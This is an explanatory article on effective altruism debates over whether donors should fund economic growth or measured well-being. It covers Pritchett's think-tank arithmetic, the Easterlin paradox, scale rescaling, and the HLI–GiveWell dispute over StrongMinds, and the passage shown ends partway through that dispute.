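# Economic growth or measured well-being: a debate within effective altruism

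## The 2020 argument for funding economic growth

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of helping others which do the most good per dollar. Its members disagree about what donors should aim for to improve the lives of people alive today. Some favour economic growth, meaning a lasting rise in gross domestic product (GDP) per head, the value of what a country produces in a year divided by its population. Others would judge every programme by what people report about their own well-being.

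Most of the movement's money for global poverty has followed the recommendations of GiveWell, an American charity evaluator that publishes a short list of top charities and directs donations to them. In 2020 every charity on that list ran a programme that researchers had studied in randomised controlled trials (RCTs), which assign people or places by chance to receive a programme or not, and compare the results. Typical programmes were malaria net distribution and deworming, the mass treatment of children for intestinal worms.

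GiveWell uses cash transfers as its benchmark. The charity GiveDirectly gives money without conditions to very poor households, mainly in Africa, and GiveWell has rated its top charities as roughly ten times as valuable as such transfers. These comparisons rest on a common assumption in economics, that welfare rises with the logarithm of income. Each doubling of income then adds the same amount of welfare, and a dollar does about 100 times as much good for someone who consumes a hundredth as much.

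The rival measure comes from surveys that ask people how satisfied they are with their life as a whole, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. Their answers measure life satisfaction, which together with self-reported happiness makes up what researchers call subjective well-being. Some evaluators compare programmes by counting WELLBYs, or well-being-adjusted life years. One WELLBY is one point on a 0 to 10 well-being scale for one person for one year, so a programme that raises someone from 5 to 6 for two years produces two WELLBYs.

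### Hillebrandt and Halstead's claims

In January 2020 Hauke Hillebrandt and John Halstead criticised the reliance on trials in *Growth and the case against randomista development*, a long post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. By "randomista development" they mean aid limited to programmes that RCTs can test, which includes vaccine research and the crop science behind the Green Revolution. They argue against the low-risk form, in which donors directly fund nets, pills or cash transfers, and leave open whether funding growth is also better than the riskier forms.

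They call three of their claims weak, meaning that a reader need not concede much to accept them. The first is that prominent economists have given plausible arguments that research and advocacy for growth in low- and middle-income countries do more good per dollar than randomista development. The second is that effective altruists have paid these arguments too little attention, and the third is that checking them should be a priority for anyone in the movement who focuses on people now living. They also make the stronger claims that improving health is not the best way to increase growth, and that about four person-years of research would find growth-related donation opportunities "substantially better than GiveWell's top charities".

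The argument relies on GDP per head as a guide to welfare. The main support for this is a welfare measure that the economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow built in 2016 from consumption, leisure, inequality and mortality. Across countries, it has a 0.96 correlation with GDP per head. Individual countries can still depart widely from the pattern. France has about 60% of American GDP per head but 92% of American welfare on this measure, because the French live longer, work less and share income more equally. Part of the correlation results from the measure's design, since it includes consumption.

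Self-reported life satisfaction also tends to be higher in richer countries. On a chart of life satisfaction against GDP per head, no country above $20,000 averages below 5 out of 10, and almost none below $3,000 averages above 5. Hillebrandt and Halstead accept that GDP leaves out much, including leisure, inequality, public goods, social connection and length of life, but they argue that low income limits what a country can do for its people. However, the chart compares countries at one moment, and a commenter under the post objected that it cannot show how satisfaction changes as a country grows. That question is the subject of the Easterlin paradox, the finding that countries that grow faster over the long run do not become happier faster.

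A second argument is about what has ended poverty. In a survey of 4,000 people in three Indian states who had escaped poverty, three credited help from a charity and one credited winning the lottery. Differences between national anti-poverty programmes explain at most 1.2% of the variation in poverty rates between countries after accounting for median income. The two authors add that nobody lists deworming among the top thousand causes of the economic transformation since 1950. These facts are evidence about the total effect of such programmes, but they are weak evidence about the return on each dollar spent. A cheap treatment that few countries have used could explain almost none of the difference in poverty between Denmark and Kenya and still be an excellent use of money. The case for growth therefore needs a comparison of costs and returns.

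### Pritchett's arithmetic

That comparison comes from Lant Pritchett, a development economist who worked at the World Bank for many years and had moved to Oxford by the time of the post. His example of a good trial-tested programme is the Graduation approach, which gives very poor households a productive asset such as livestock, along with training, income support, a savings plan and healthcare. Researchers tested it in six countries, and incomes in the third year rose in five of them. On average, each dollar spent returned $1.60 in net present value, which discounts later gains to today's money. A donor who spent $1 billion on Graduation in Ethiopia, which has about 100 million people, would produce a gain of $1.6 billion, or $16 per person.

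Growth episodes involve much larger sums. Pritchett and his co-authors identified when countries' growth rates shifted and compared what followed with each country's previous path. They valued the twenty largest accelerations at $30 trillion and the twenty largest slowdowns at minus $35 trillion. Even a small chance of influencing such an episode could be worth a lot. Pritchett tries to show this with the example of the Indian Council for Research on International Economic Relations (ICRIER), a Delhi think tank that the Ford Foundation helped to fund. India liberalised its economy from 1991, and Pritchett estimates that the accelerations that followed added $3.6 trillion to its output.

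Suppose, he writes, that Ford gave $36 million. In the optimistic case the gift raised the chance that ICRIER came to exist as an effective think tank by 50 percentage points, and ICRIER raised the chance that India adopted the reforms by 10:

0.5 × 0.1 × $3.6 trillion = $180 billion

That is 5,000 times the grant. In the pessimistic case the two figures are 10% and 1%, which gives $3.6 billion, or 100 times the grant. Spending the same money on girls' schooling would have gained $7.2 million, assuming a generous 20% return.

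Simple arithmetic on Pritchett's inputs, though not a figure of his, gives the joint probability below which Graduation would be the better investment. At a 1.6-fold return, $36 million spent on Graduation yields $57.6 million. Dividing that by $3.6 trillion gives a threshold of about 1 in 62,500. Hillebrandt and Halstead put GiveWell's malaria charities at roughly three times the value of Graduation, so using those charities as the comparison would raise the threshold to about 1 in 21,000. Pritchett's pessimistic case, at 1 in 1,000, is well above both thresholds.

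Hillebrandt and Halstead apply the same test to whole institutions. They estimate that the world's economists cost $6 billion a year, or $300 billion over fifty years. China's acceleration after 1977 was worth $14 trillion, so the profession was more cost-effective than Graduation even if its only effect in those fifty years was to make that acceleration 4 percentage points more likely. In their spreadsheet, the ICRIER grant is 2,918 times as cost-effective as Graduation. Under other assumptions, which they also publish, the cost-effectiveness of the two approaches is of a similar order of magnitude.

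All these sums count dollars of output rather than well-being, and the dollars go to different people. Graduation reaches the poorest households in a village, while the later years of a growth episode enrich people who are already better off, as the authors acknowledge. On the logarithmic assumption, if the average beneficiary of growth consumes ten times as much as a Graduation household, each dollar counts for a tenth as much and the break-even chance rises to 1 in 6,250. Pritchett's figures still favour growth after that correction. It is harder to tell whether national growth raises reported satisfaction at all. Soon after the post appeared, Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the movement, asked for an analysis in terms of reported satisfaction, and Halstead agreed that it would be the better test.

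### Whether donors can influence growth

The argument now depends on the probabilities, and the best-known sceptics doubt that economists know how to cause growth at all. Chris Blattman, a development economist who runs trials, has said that the case for growth advocacy rests partly on faith, because nobody can easily trace a growth economist's salary to a better life forty years later. Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo, who shared the 2019 Nobel prize in economics for their experimental work on poverty, argue much the same in their essay *How Poverty Ends*.

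Pritchett answers with historical examples, noting that the governments of China, India, Vietnam and Indonesia said they were changing policy because of economic evidence and did so, and that their economies then grew much faster. Venezuela's leaders ignored predictions of disaster, which came true. He admits that Latin America's "lost decades" and the slump in parts of the former Soviet bloc followed reforms that economists had recommended, but replies that many widely prescribed medicines also do not help most of the patients who take them.

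The history is good evidence that economic advice sometimes matters, but much weaker evidence of what another grant would achieve now. One commenter argued that the worst policies have become rare, that China and Singapore succeeded by departing from orthodoxy in the details, and that the remaining obstacles are political. Hillebrandt replied that a fifth of all countries, and a quarter of those in sub-Saharan Africa, still have policies that clearly hold back growth. These figures don't show whether a foreign donor could change those policies.

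In a later post, *Economic policy in poor countries*, Halstead argued from Open Philanthropy's grants for policy advocacy in the United States. Open Philanthropy made these grants when it expected each dollar to raise American incomes by at least $100, a gain it valued as much as $1 for a GiveDirectly recipient. Halstead reasoned that if lobbying over Californian planning law can be that productive, lobbying over economic policy in Kenya should do far more good, because the people who gain are much poorer. On this reasoning, either the American grants do less good than Open Philanthropy believed, or policy work in poor countries does more good per dollar than GiveWell's charities.

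An economist who has run RCTs in rich and poor countries, and who had advised on a follow-up to the 2020 post, replied in the same thread. The economist argued that most poor countries have far smaller populations than the United States and less stable governments, so a reform there reaches fewer people and may not last. Foreign donors would also first have to build local knowledge and connections. The economist added that a philanthropist can buy bednets but not a tariff cut, and that the size of a reform's potential benefits doesn't indicate a donor's chance of bringing it about.

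The economist had also looked into ICRIER. In its twentieth-anniversary report, the institute thanks Ford for $250,000, and its 2002 annual report shows an endowment of just over $2 million, so $36 million looks far too high. ICRIER also doesn't claim credit in the anniversary report for the 1991 reforms or the growth that followed. Later in the exchange, the economist guessed that the chance of ICRIER having changed Indian policy was about one in a million, compared with one in a hundred in Pritchett's pessimistic case.

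One correction lowers the return, while the other raises it by making the grant smaller. The table shows the resulting returns, using the $3.6 trillion figure in every row. Its last row combines the one-in-a-million guess with Pritchett's lower figure of 10% for Ford's part in creating the think tank.

| Joint chance that the grant brought about the growth | Expected output | Return on $36 million | Return on $250,000 |
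|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (Pritchett, optimistic) | $180 billion | 5,000-fold | 720,000-fold |
| 0.1% (Pritchett, pessimistic) | $3.6 billion | 100-fold | 14,400-fold |
| 1 in 62,500 (break-even with Graduation at $36 million) | $57.6 million | 1.6-fold | 230-fold |
| 1 in 10 million | $360,000 | 0.01-fold | 1.4-fold |

The method's estimates range from a hundredth of the money put in to 720,000 times that money, depending on whose guess is used, so it cannot rank growth against bednets. It can show that the question deserves work, and the three weak claims require only that. Halstead had not checked the ICRIER figures. He welcomed the scrutiny and called the case illustrative, since economists have influenced policy in many other places. In *Economic growth, to a non-development economist friend*, Pritchett has since restated the example with a gain of about $2 trillion and a grant of tens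 of millions. He notes that the expected gain is still enormous at a 1% chance of success, and he compares such grants to cheap lottery tickets with very large prizes.

The case for programmes tested in trials has weaknesses too. Halstead objects that GiveWell's case for deworming as a way to raise incomes depends on one disputed Kenyan trial. An economist who reviewed that evidence for GiveWell thinks it is reasonable to expect an income gain of around 10%. Pritchett questions whether trial results apply in other countries. In his tests, the average result from trials elsewhere predicted a programme's effect in a given country less accurately than a cruder, non-experimental estimate from that country's data.

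Advocacy can also do harm. Economists contributed to some of the slowdowns in Pritchett's data, and the ICRIER calculation leaves out advice that makes a country poorer. Hillebrandt and Halstead reply that a critic cannot hold both that advocacy changes nothing and that it is dangerous. They add that cash transfers may have hurt neighbours who received none, and that the record since 1950 is strongly positive overall. The first reply works only against someone who makes both complaints. A donor who thinks advocacy sometimes helps and sometimes harms still has to subtract the harm. Advocacy can do harm in rich countries too. *Critique of OpenPhil's macroeconomic policy advocacy* sets out an argument that Open Philanthropy's American grants in 2021 helped to loosen fiscal and monetary policy and so contributed to excessive inflation.

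The two authors concede more on politics. Trade liberalisation divides people in a way that bednets do not, and Western funding for it in a poor country invites suspicion. They count this against their proposal, but point out that effective altruist donors already fund work on migration and criminal justice.

The last common objection is that the field is crowded, with governments, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund all working on growth. Hillebrandt and Halstead reply that funding should be compared with the size of the problem, which they put in the tens of trillions of dollars. An academic economist who commented on the post was unconvinced, arguing that the world already has a great many economists and the case against the worst policies is well known, so it is hard to see what a few more think tanks would add. The economist's position seems stronger until someone names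 a particular organisation and shows what it would do with the money.

### What funders did next

GiveWell replied under the post that it would widen its research gradually, starting with health policy such as lead paint and pesticide regulation, and that growth would be especially hard to analyse because so many things affect it. Founders Pledge, where Halstead then worked, came closest to testing the argument directly. The charity advises entrepreneurs who have promised to give away part of their wealth. Two of its researchers, Clare and Goth (2020), concluded in *Can we drive development at scale?* that growth brings long-run benefits but that experts agree on little about which interventions would produce it. They recommended no organisation and called for further research.

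The two sides interpret that result differently. Halstead says his team stopped after about six months of staff time because it could not promise enough money to the groups it would be evaluating. He remained more than 95% confident that four person-years would find something better than GiveWell's charities. The economist in the later thread found it discouraging that so much effort by able people had not produced "a single plausible example", and expected the same outcome after four years.

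Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has begun to fund growth without waiting for that search. In October 2024 it announced a programme for low- and middle-income countries, jointly with the Livelihood Impact Fund, with at least $40 million for the first three years. The programme, led by Justin Sandefur, funds policy research and advice in poorer countries and related advocacy in rich ones, according to Coefficient Giving's *Global Growth* page. The strategies under consideration include manufacturing for export, energy access, sovereign debt relief and trade links with advanced economies. According to an earlier version of the page, *Economic Growth in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, Open Philanthropy sought grantees from poorer countries with deep experience of domestic policymaking, which partly answers the complaint that outsiders lack local knowledge.

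Growth in rich countries gets more money than growth in poorer ones. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025) links to the launch of a $120 million Abundance and Growth Fund. According to Wikipedia's article *Coefficient Giving*, the fund will spend the money over three years, and its donors include Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe. The fund supports Coefficient Giving's *Abundance and Growth* agenda of housing reform, innovation policy and energy infrastructure, mainly in the United States. By Halstead's argument, the larger sum should have gone to the poorer countries.

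Trial-tested charity still gets far more funding than the growth programme for poor countries. GiveWell reports that Coefficient Giving has set aside $175 million in 2026 for opportunities GiveWell recommends. The $40 million minimum for growth in poor countries comes to about $13 million a year if spread evenly.

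## Whether countries become happier as they grow richer

The 2020 argument measures output in dollars, but a richer country isn't necessarily a more satisfied one. Richard Easterlin, the first economist to study happiness data, questioned the link between income and happiness in 1974, when he found no lasting upward trend in American happiness despite rising incomes. The Easterlin paradox combines two findings. At any one time, richer people report more happiness than poorer people, and people in richer countries report more than people in poorer countries. Over the long run, however, happiness doesn't rise any faster in the countries that grow fastest.

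Economists broadly accept the first finding but still argue about the second, which allows for happiness to rise over time. Most countries with long survey records have become happier, but according to the paradox their gains don't track their growth rates. The paradox concerns only the long-run trend, so short-run movements don't count against it. Happiness in the United States, for example, fell sharply in the recession of 2007–2009 and recovered with the economy.

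### How economists test the paradox

Effective altruists have argued about the test in Easterlin and O'Connor's handbook chapter *The Easterlin Paradox* (2022). For each country, the two economists estimate the yearly change in happiness by fitting a straight line through average survey scores, and calculate the growth rate of GDP per head over the same period. They then check whether happiness rises faster in countries with faster economic growth. They leave out countries with less than 12 years of data, because a short series may cover only a boom or only a slump.

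They use two sets of surveys. The World Values Survey and its European counterpart ask about life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 10, and cover 67 countries between 1981 and 2019. The Gallup World Poll covers 123 countries, but only from 2005. It asks people to place themselves on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best.

The result depends on how the test treats former communist countries. Their economies collapsed around 1990 and took many years to recover. In 13 of the 67 countries, the happiness surveys began too late to record most of the collapse. Easterlin and O'Connor call these "expansion-only" countries and separate them from the other, "full-cycle" countries, because data that cover only the recovery show a short-run rise rather than a trend. Gallup's surveys started so late that all 27 transition countries are excluded from that dataset.

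Among the full-cycle countries, one extra percentage point of annual growth is associated with an extra 0.001 points of happiness a year in the first dataset and 0.002 in the second. At those rates, a country would need 1,000 years of the faster growth to gain one point in the first dataset and 500 years in the second. Adding the excluded countries back makes the slope steeper and statistically significant in both datasets.

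There is good reason to exclude the 13 expansion-only countries. They grew by 5.1% a year on average and gained 0.092 happiness points a year, compared with 2.3% and 0.002 points in developed countries. But among the 13, faster growth did not bring a faster recovery in happiness, so the steeper line mostly reflects the gap between recovering countries and everyone else. However, excluding them removes about a fifth of the countries in the test, which grew faster than average, and leaves less variation from which to detect an effect.

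### Plant's case against relying on growth

Michael Plant works at the Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by their effect on self-reported well-being. In a March 2022 talk, he used these results to argue against the view, which he attributed to the economist Tyler Cowen, that societies mainly need a higher long-run growth rate. He said that if a country's average life satisfaction were 6 and its growth rate rose from 2% to 3%, reaching 7 would take between 500 and 1,000 years. He concluded that anyone who wants to raise average well-being should look for what raises it directly, and tentatively suggested job security, mental health care, cleaner air and shorter commutes.

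Two psychological mechanisms, social comparison and adaptation, could produce the paradox. People judge their income against the incomes of those around them, so a person feels better off when only their own income rises, but a rise in everyone's income leaves each person's rank unchanged. People also get used to what they own and stop noticing it. Plant's example is the iPhone, which has improved with every model without making its owners lastingly happier.

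Plant was less sure about poor countries, which were the subject of the 2020 post. Satisfaction in China fell and then recovered during three decades of very fast growth, and in India it declined, but few other poor countries have long records. His own institute had found that cash transfers to very poor people raise their well-being slightly for several years. He allowed that growth may help the very poor quite a bit and stop mattering at some higher income that nobody has yet identified.

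### Albinsky's reply

Vadim Albinsky, a researcher at Founders Pledge, accepted the two coefficients and argued that they are larger than they look. He began by changing the unit. Effective altruists usually value income by the doubling, whereas Easterlin and O'Connor report the effect of a percentage point of growth. An economy that grows at 3% instead of 2% takes 71 years to become twice as rich as it would otherwise have been. Multiplying the annual coefficients by 71, with the Gallup figure at its less rounded value of 0.0024, gives the gain from one income doubling:

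0.001 × 71 = 0.07 points

0.0024 × 71 = 0.17 points

He compared these with the Happier Lives Institute's pooled results from studies of cash transfers. Doubling a recipient's income raised well-being by 0.1 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread), or about 0.2 points on the 0 to 10 scale. Other household members probably gain less, which brings the average to about 0.14 points. The two growth estimates lie on either side of that figure, so national growth seems to do roughly as much for each person as a cash transfer of the same proportional size. Comparing countries at one time still gives a larger figure, about 0.5 points per doubling.

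Small gains add up across a population. Albinsky imagined a programme that raised growth from 2% to 3% for forty years in a country with as many people as Ethiopia, though he didn't claim that anyone knew how to achieve this. Discounting later gains by 4% a year, as GiveWell does, he estimated that the programme would be equivalent to about 400 million person-years of doubled income. He calculated that effective altruists should be happy to pay $10 billion for it, or about $25 per person-year, even if it had to match GiveWell's top charities, at ten times the cost-effectiveness of cash transfers.

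Albinsky then changed some of the choices behind the Gallup estimate. Easterlin and O'Connor count China as a transition economy, and he thought India was one too because it had gradually moved away from socialism. Leaving out India as well raised the estimate from 0.17 to 0.3 points per doubling. Using survey scores from 2020 instead of 2019 also gave 0.3, but this may partly reflect a short-run slump, since output fell in most countries in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. In the chapter's own alternative estimates, including the transition countries or adding eight countries with only 10 or 11 years of data gave about 0.4.

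Finally, Albinsky ran the same regression with three of the suggested alternatives in place of GDP. Better health had an effect about a tenth as large as that of growth, or a negative one, depending on which countries he included. Countries that lost more years of life to pollution tended to become happier, and those that improved their safety nets tended to become less happy. He had little confidence in these results, and the safety-net data covered only about 30 countries. Because the method implausibly suggests that pollution is good for people, its results for GDP are also weak evidence.

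O'Connor replied to Albinsky online that the safety-net figures measured spending, which rises automatically when unemployment does. In separate research on Europe, O'Connor and Easterlin had found that happiness rose more where welfare states became more generous. O'Connor also rejected the conversion into doublings, because a sudden doubling of one person's income differs from a doubling spread over 71 years. O'Connor calculated a much lower figure of 0.004 points per doubling. The objection about time is fair, since people have longer to adapt to slow growth, but the lower figure is wrong because it is based on 32 doublings in 71 years. An economy growing at 3% doubles about three times in that period, and only one of those doublings comes from the extra growth.

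### What Plant and Albinsky agreed on

Plant answered that the regressions cannot show whether growth has any effect, because their standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in the estimates, are larger than the coefficients. He credited this point to the economist Caspar Kaiser. The published standard errors of 0.002 and 0.003 imply 95% ranges of roughly −0.2 to 0.35 points per doubling in the first dataset and −0.25 to 0.6 in the second. Both ranges include zero, and the second also includes the 0.5 points that come from comparing countries at one time. The Gallup data are therefore compatible with the paradox and with its complete absence. For the same reason, Plant attributed the higher figures in Albinsky's re-runs to luck, and Albinsky replied that this sensitivity to luck was his point.

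They still disagreed about what to believe when the data are this poor. Stephen Clare, who had co-written the Founders Pledge report on growth, suggested starting from other evidence, such as the cash transfer results. Albinsky agreed, and added that an imprecise estimate of about the same size is no reason to move that starting estimate towards zero. Plant objected that transfers make a few people richer while most of society stays as it was, so part of the benefit may come from comparison with others. That explanation fits poorly with his own institute's analysis, which, to his surprise, found no average effect on people in nearby villages, though it had little data on them.

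Plant also still thought the effects were small. He noted that at 0.1 points per doubling, a country would need ten doublings to gain one point, which would make it about 1,000 times richer. But he treated the cash transfer result of 0.1 standard deviations as if it were 0.1 points. At the household average of 0.14 points, a one-point gain would take about seven doublings, and at Albinsky's higher estimate of 0.3, it would take three or four. He estimates that Ethiopia is about six doublings behind the United States.

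Plant and Albinsky eventually agreed that there is too little data to say whether the paradox holds. Plant still doubted that growth should be a priority, because its effects seemed small and he knew of no reliable way to raise a country's growth rate by a percentage point. Albinsky was also hesitant, but mainly because he doubted that donors could produce growth and worried about the risks of trying. Their remaining doubts are therefore largely about the probabilities in Pritchett's calculation.

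A commenter on Plant's talk objected that the paradox concerns only average well-being. Someone who cares about total well-being also values there being more people with good lives, and growth could increase that number without changing the average. Growth may not have this effect, since families tend to have fewer children as countries get richer, but a flat average is not enough to show that total well-being hasn't risen. Averages also don't show how satisfaction is distributed. Jon Clifton, Gallup's chief executive, has reported that the share of people who rate their lives a 10 rose from 3.4% to 7.4% in about fifteen years, while the share who rate them 0 rose from 1.6% to 7.6%.

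### Poor countries and the figure of 100 years

In an August 2026 review, also titled *The Easterlin Paradox*, O'Connor argues that the paradox holds in poor countries too. Across 71 less-developed countries in the Gallup data, the link between growth and happiness trends was weaker than in developed countries, though it should be stronger if money matters most to the poor. The link was not statistically significant in either group. Nigeria's GDP per head was below $1,000 in 1990 and had more than quintupled by 2012, while life satisfaction fell. Brazil's more than doubled, and satisfaction rose only modestly. Satisfaction rose with income in South Africa and Russia, but O'Connor attributes the gains to the end of apartheid and of communism.

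Albinsky also found it hard to believe that Ethiopia could reach American income and remain as dissatisfied as a poor country, because it would then be an extreme outlier. Easterlin's "head-start" hypothesis, discussed in the review, gives a reason to doubt this argument. Northwestern Europe industrialised first and was also first to adopt worker protections and social safety nets. Prosperity and happiness then spread to other countries in a similar order, without one necessarily causing the other. On this account a country could become happier without first becoming rich, and O'Connor has cited Costa Rica as an example.

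Other economists have found that happiness does rise with GDP per head in low-income countries. Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, followed Gallup ladder scores year by year in 106 countries from 2009 to 2019. Their estimate for the 24 low-income countries converts to about 0.6 points per doubling of GDP per head, or 0.24 once they hold constant factors such as social support, life expectancy and freedom. The lower figure may understate the benefit of growth, because growth can itself improve health and social support. They found no significant relationship over time in high-income countries. In *Does becoming richer make people happier*, the same economists call growth "indispensable" for improving well-being in lower-income nations.

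O'Connor objects to this kind of study because year-to-year data mainly reflect booms and slumps. Oparina and colleagues had only eleven years of data and would have preferred a longer period. But the Gallup trends that O'Connor cites for poor countries cover only about 14 years on average, so they have much the same weakness. It is plausible that growth makes people in poor countries happier, but neither side has long enough records to confirm this or rule it out.

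O'Connor's review also gives a much shorter time for growth to add a point of happiness, about 100 years instead of 500 to 1,000. Easterlin and O'Connor calculated the longer times from the full-cycle coefficients, 0.002 and 0.001, while the review uses the largest coefficient in their chapter. That coefficient would have to be about 0.01 to give 100 years, and it probably comes from a regression that includes the expansion-only countries, since they make the slope steeper. O'Connor presents the 100-year figure as evidence that growth matters little even on the most favourable estimate.

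That argument is less convincing in Albinsky's unit, points per doubling of income. A coefficient of 0.01 equals about 0.7 points per doubling, more than the 0.5 found by comparing rich and poor countries. Even at 0.5 points per doubling, an extra percentage point of growth would take about 140 years to add a point. One percentage point of growth is a small change, so a long wait is no sign of a paradox. The table gives the main estimates in both units.

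| Basis of the estimate | Points per income doubling | Years for one extra percentage point of growth to add one point |
|---|---|---|
| Full-cycle countries, World Values Survey | 0.07 | 1,000 |
| Cash transfers, average household member | 0.14 | 510 |
| Full-cycle countries, Gallup | 0.17 | 420 (500 with the rounded coefficient) |
| Gallup without India, or with 2020 scores | 0.3 | 240 |
| Transition countries included | 0.4 | 180 |
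| Countries compared at one time | 0.5 | 140 |
| Largest estimate in the 2022 chapter, from O'Connor's figure | 0.7 | 100 |

### Whether the scale has stretched

All the estimates over time assume that a score of 7 means the same thing in every year. This assumption fails if people rescale, or change what they mean by a given score over time. If people now expect more of a life before they call it a 10, a country could become much happier while its average score stayed flat. Rescaling differs from adaptation, in which a person needs, say, ever better restaurants to feel the same pleasure, so a flat score is correct. A person who has rescaled enjoys each restaurant more than the last but still rates it 7 because their idea of a 10 has improved, which makes the flat score misleading.

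For his 2025 undergraduate dissertation, Charlie Harrison looked for rescaling in about 650,000 observations from a German survey that interviews the same people repeatedly. He reasoned that if each point on the scale now stands for a larger change in well-being, a life event should move scores by less than it used to. He studied six events: the death of a partner, the death of a parent, unemployment, separation, a new relationship and moving in with a partner. Their average effect on reported life satisfaction, with more weight on the events he could measure precisely, fell by about 40% between 1991 and 2022. The fall persisted when he allowed for changes in age, education and how common the events were.

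To turn this into an estimate of happiness, Harrison assumed that the events affect people as much as they ever did and that a life people score 0 is as bad as it was in 1991. He calls both assumptions strong. If they hold, the scale has stretched by about 60%, and today's scores must be multiplied by 1.6 to match the old one. A reported 7 would become 11.2, above the top of the 1991 scale, which suggests that the correction is too large. A stretched scale should also shrink the effects of all six events, but only those of unemployment, moving in with a partner and the death of a parent shrank, while the other three stayed fairly stable. Unemployment counts for more in the average because it is common enough to measure precisely, and losing a job may simply have become less painful.

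The economists Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik use people's memories instead. Someone who answered 7 in 2010 but in 2015 remembers having been at 6 may now be using a more demanding scale. According to Harrison, their 2025 work suggests that surveys understate American happiness by 80% to 140%. With this method, it is hard to tell a changed scale from a faulty memory or a wish to believe that life has improved. O'Connor's review cites their 2026 article, *Is it possible to raise national happiness?*, on the worry that rising standards will keep scores flat indefinitely. O'Connor answers that reported happiness has risen over long periods in most countries. This is evidence against complete rescaling, but it is consistent with partial rescaling.

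In his 2022 talk, Plant had doubted that rescaling was large. He argued that people want others to understand their answers, so they take 10 to be the happiest a person can realistically be and 0 the least happy. When the polling company YouGov asked Americans to put numbers on words such as "terrible" and "excellent", they largely agreed with one another, and almost everyone gave "perfect" a 10. Plant also cited 2020 work by Prati and Senik as evidence that individuals keep the same scale over their own lives. He had no direct evidence that scales stay the same between generations, but he thought people would have noticed if their grandparents meant something very different by the same words.

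Several commenters were unconvinced. One pointed out that the best life a person could realistically have in 2022 included travel, food and entertainment that nobody could have had in 1922. Another suggested that the meanings of words and numbers could shift together, which a poll taken at one moment would not reveal.

Even a large stretch would not by itself overturn Easterlin and O'Connor's test, because they compare countries with one another. Rescaling would hide a benefit of growth only if scales stretched faster where incomes rose faster. Harrison thinks rising income is the main cause of rescaling, which would produce that pattern, but data from Germany alone cannot confirm it. Researchers would need to repeat his analysis in countries with very different growth rates.

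## The StrongMinds dispute and what a WELLBY estimate rests on

The 0 to 10 scales that economists use to compare countries can also be used to compare charities. Michael Plant founded the Happier Lives Institute (HLI) in 2019 to do this, and still leads it. HLI estimates how many WELLBYs, or well-being-adjusted life years, a charity produces per $1,000. It estimates a programme's effect from trials and the charity's own data, adds any benefit to the rest of the household, and divides the total by the cost.

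HLI's best-known recommendation is StrongMinds, a charity that treats depression in Uganda, Zambia and, more recently, several other African countries. It uses group interpersonal therapy, in which participants meet weekly for about six weeks and a trained layperson helps them deal with problems such as grief, isolation or conflict at home. The Happier Lives Institute (2022) rated StrongMinds about ten times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly's cash transfers. GiveWell used much of the same evidence but reached a far lower figure.

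### HLI's original estimate

Trials of therapy rarely ask about life satisfaction, so HLI started from depression scores. It measured the benefit in SD-years, one SD-year being an improvement of one standard deviation that lasts a year. For the person treated, it estimated 1.69 SD-years, spread over up to five years. It assumed that recipients live in households of 5.85 people on average and that every other member gains 53% as much as the recipient, which raised the total to 6.06. It then treated one standard deviation of depression as equal to one of life satisfaction, or 2.17 points. Treatment cost $170 per person, so the estimate was:

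6.06 × 2.17 = 13.15 WELLBYs per treatment

13.15 ÷ 170 × 1,000 = 77 WELLBYs per $1,000

On these figures, about 70% of the benefit goes to relatives who never attend a session. The evidence that relatives benefit came from three studies of rather different programmes. One offered therapy to people caring for children with nodding syndrome, a neurological disease, and another to mothers of children with psychiatric illness. The third treated children with post-traumatic stress after road accidents. In February 2023 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the parents in the third study had become more depressed, but HLI had counted this as an improvement. Correcting the error cut the 53% to 38%, and the total to about 10.5 WELLBYs per treatment.

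### GiveWell's discounts

An earlier forum post, *StrongMinds should not be a top rated charity yet*, had already questioned the evidence, complaining that StrongMinds had stopped monitoring clients after treatment and had not done research it once promised. In March 2023 Alex Cohen, a senior researcher at GiveWell, went through HLI's calculation step by step, accepting the 1.69 SD-years as a starting point but changing most of the later steps.

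| Step | HLI | GiveWell |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the recipient | 1.69 SD-years | About the same |
| Weaker effects at scale and outside trials | No discount | × 0.75 |
| Recipients saying what they think researchers want to hear | No discount | × 0.80 |
| Publication bias | About 10%, relative to cash transfers | A further × 0.85 |
| Shorter duration | No discount | × 0.80 |
| Gain to each other household member | 53%, later 38% | 15% |
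| Points of life satisfaction per standard deviation | 2.17 | 1.56 (2.17 × 0.90 × 0.80) |
| Cost per person | $170 | $105 |
| WELLBYs per $1,000 | 77 | 17 |

The discount for scale reflects the difficulty of maintaining quality as an organisation grows. StrongMinds offered fewer sessions and slightly less training than the 2003 Ugandan trial on which it based its programme, and a 2017 trial that followed a rapid expansion found no effect. On duration, Cohen knew of no study in a low-income country that had followed recipients of group interpersonal therapy for more than 15 months. The conversion to life satisfaction has two discounts. The first is for the possibility that people without depression are still not completely satisfied with life. The second is because life satisfaction probably varies less among people with depression than in the general population, so one standard deviation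 covers fewer points.

The discount for recipients giving the answers they think are expected is harder to test. HLI cited experiments in which people's replies changed little when interviewers told them which answer was expected. Cohen doubted that an interviewer's remark could undo expectations formed over weeks of therapy.

GiveWell estimated 17 WELLBYs for StrongMinds and about 70 for additional funding to its top charities, so its best guess was that StrongMinds was 25% as cost-effective. Cohen described the adjustments as subjective and gave a range of 5% to 80%. GiveWell also ran the comparison in disability-adjusted life years, the standard measure of ill health and early death, and got about 20%. Using well-being as the measure therefore had little effect on the result. The two organisations mainly disagreed about how much the therapy helps.

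The Happier Lives Institute (HLI) objected in its *Response to GiveWell's assessment of StrongMinds* (2023) that GiveWell had cut the effect per treatment by 83%, from 10.5 WELLBYs to 1.8, through seven judgement calls and no new evidence. HLI thought the evidence clearly supported 5% of the reduction. It found another 45% plausible but uncertain in size, mainly the adjustments for conversion to life satisfaction and loss of effectiveness at scale. It disagreed with the 35% from adjustments for household spillovers and rejected the 15% from adjustments for duration. It accepted GiveWell's lower cost estimate.

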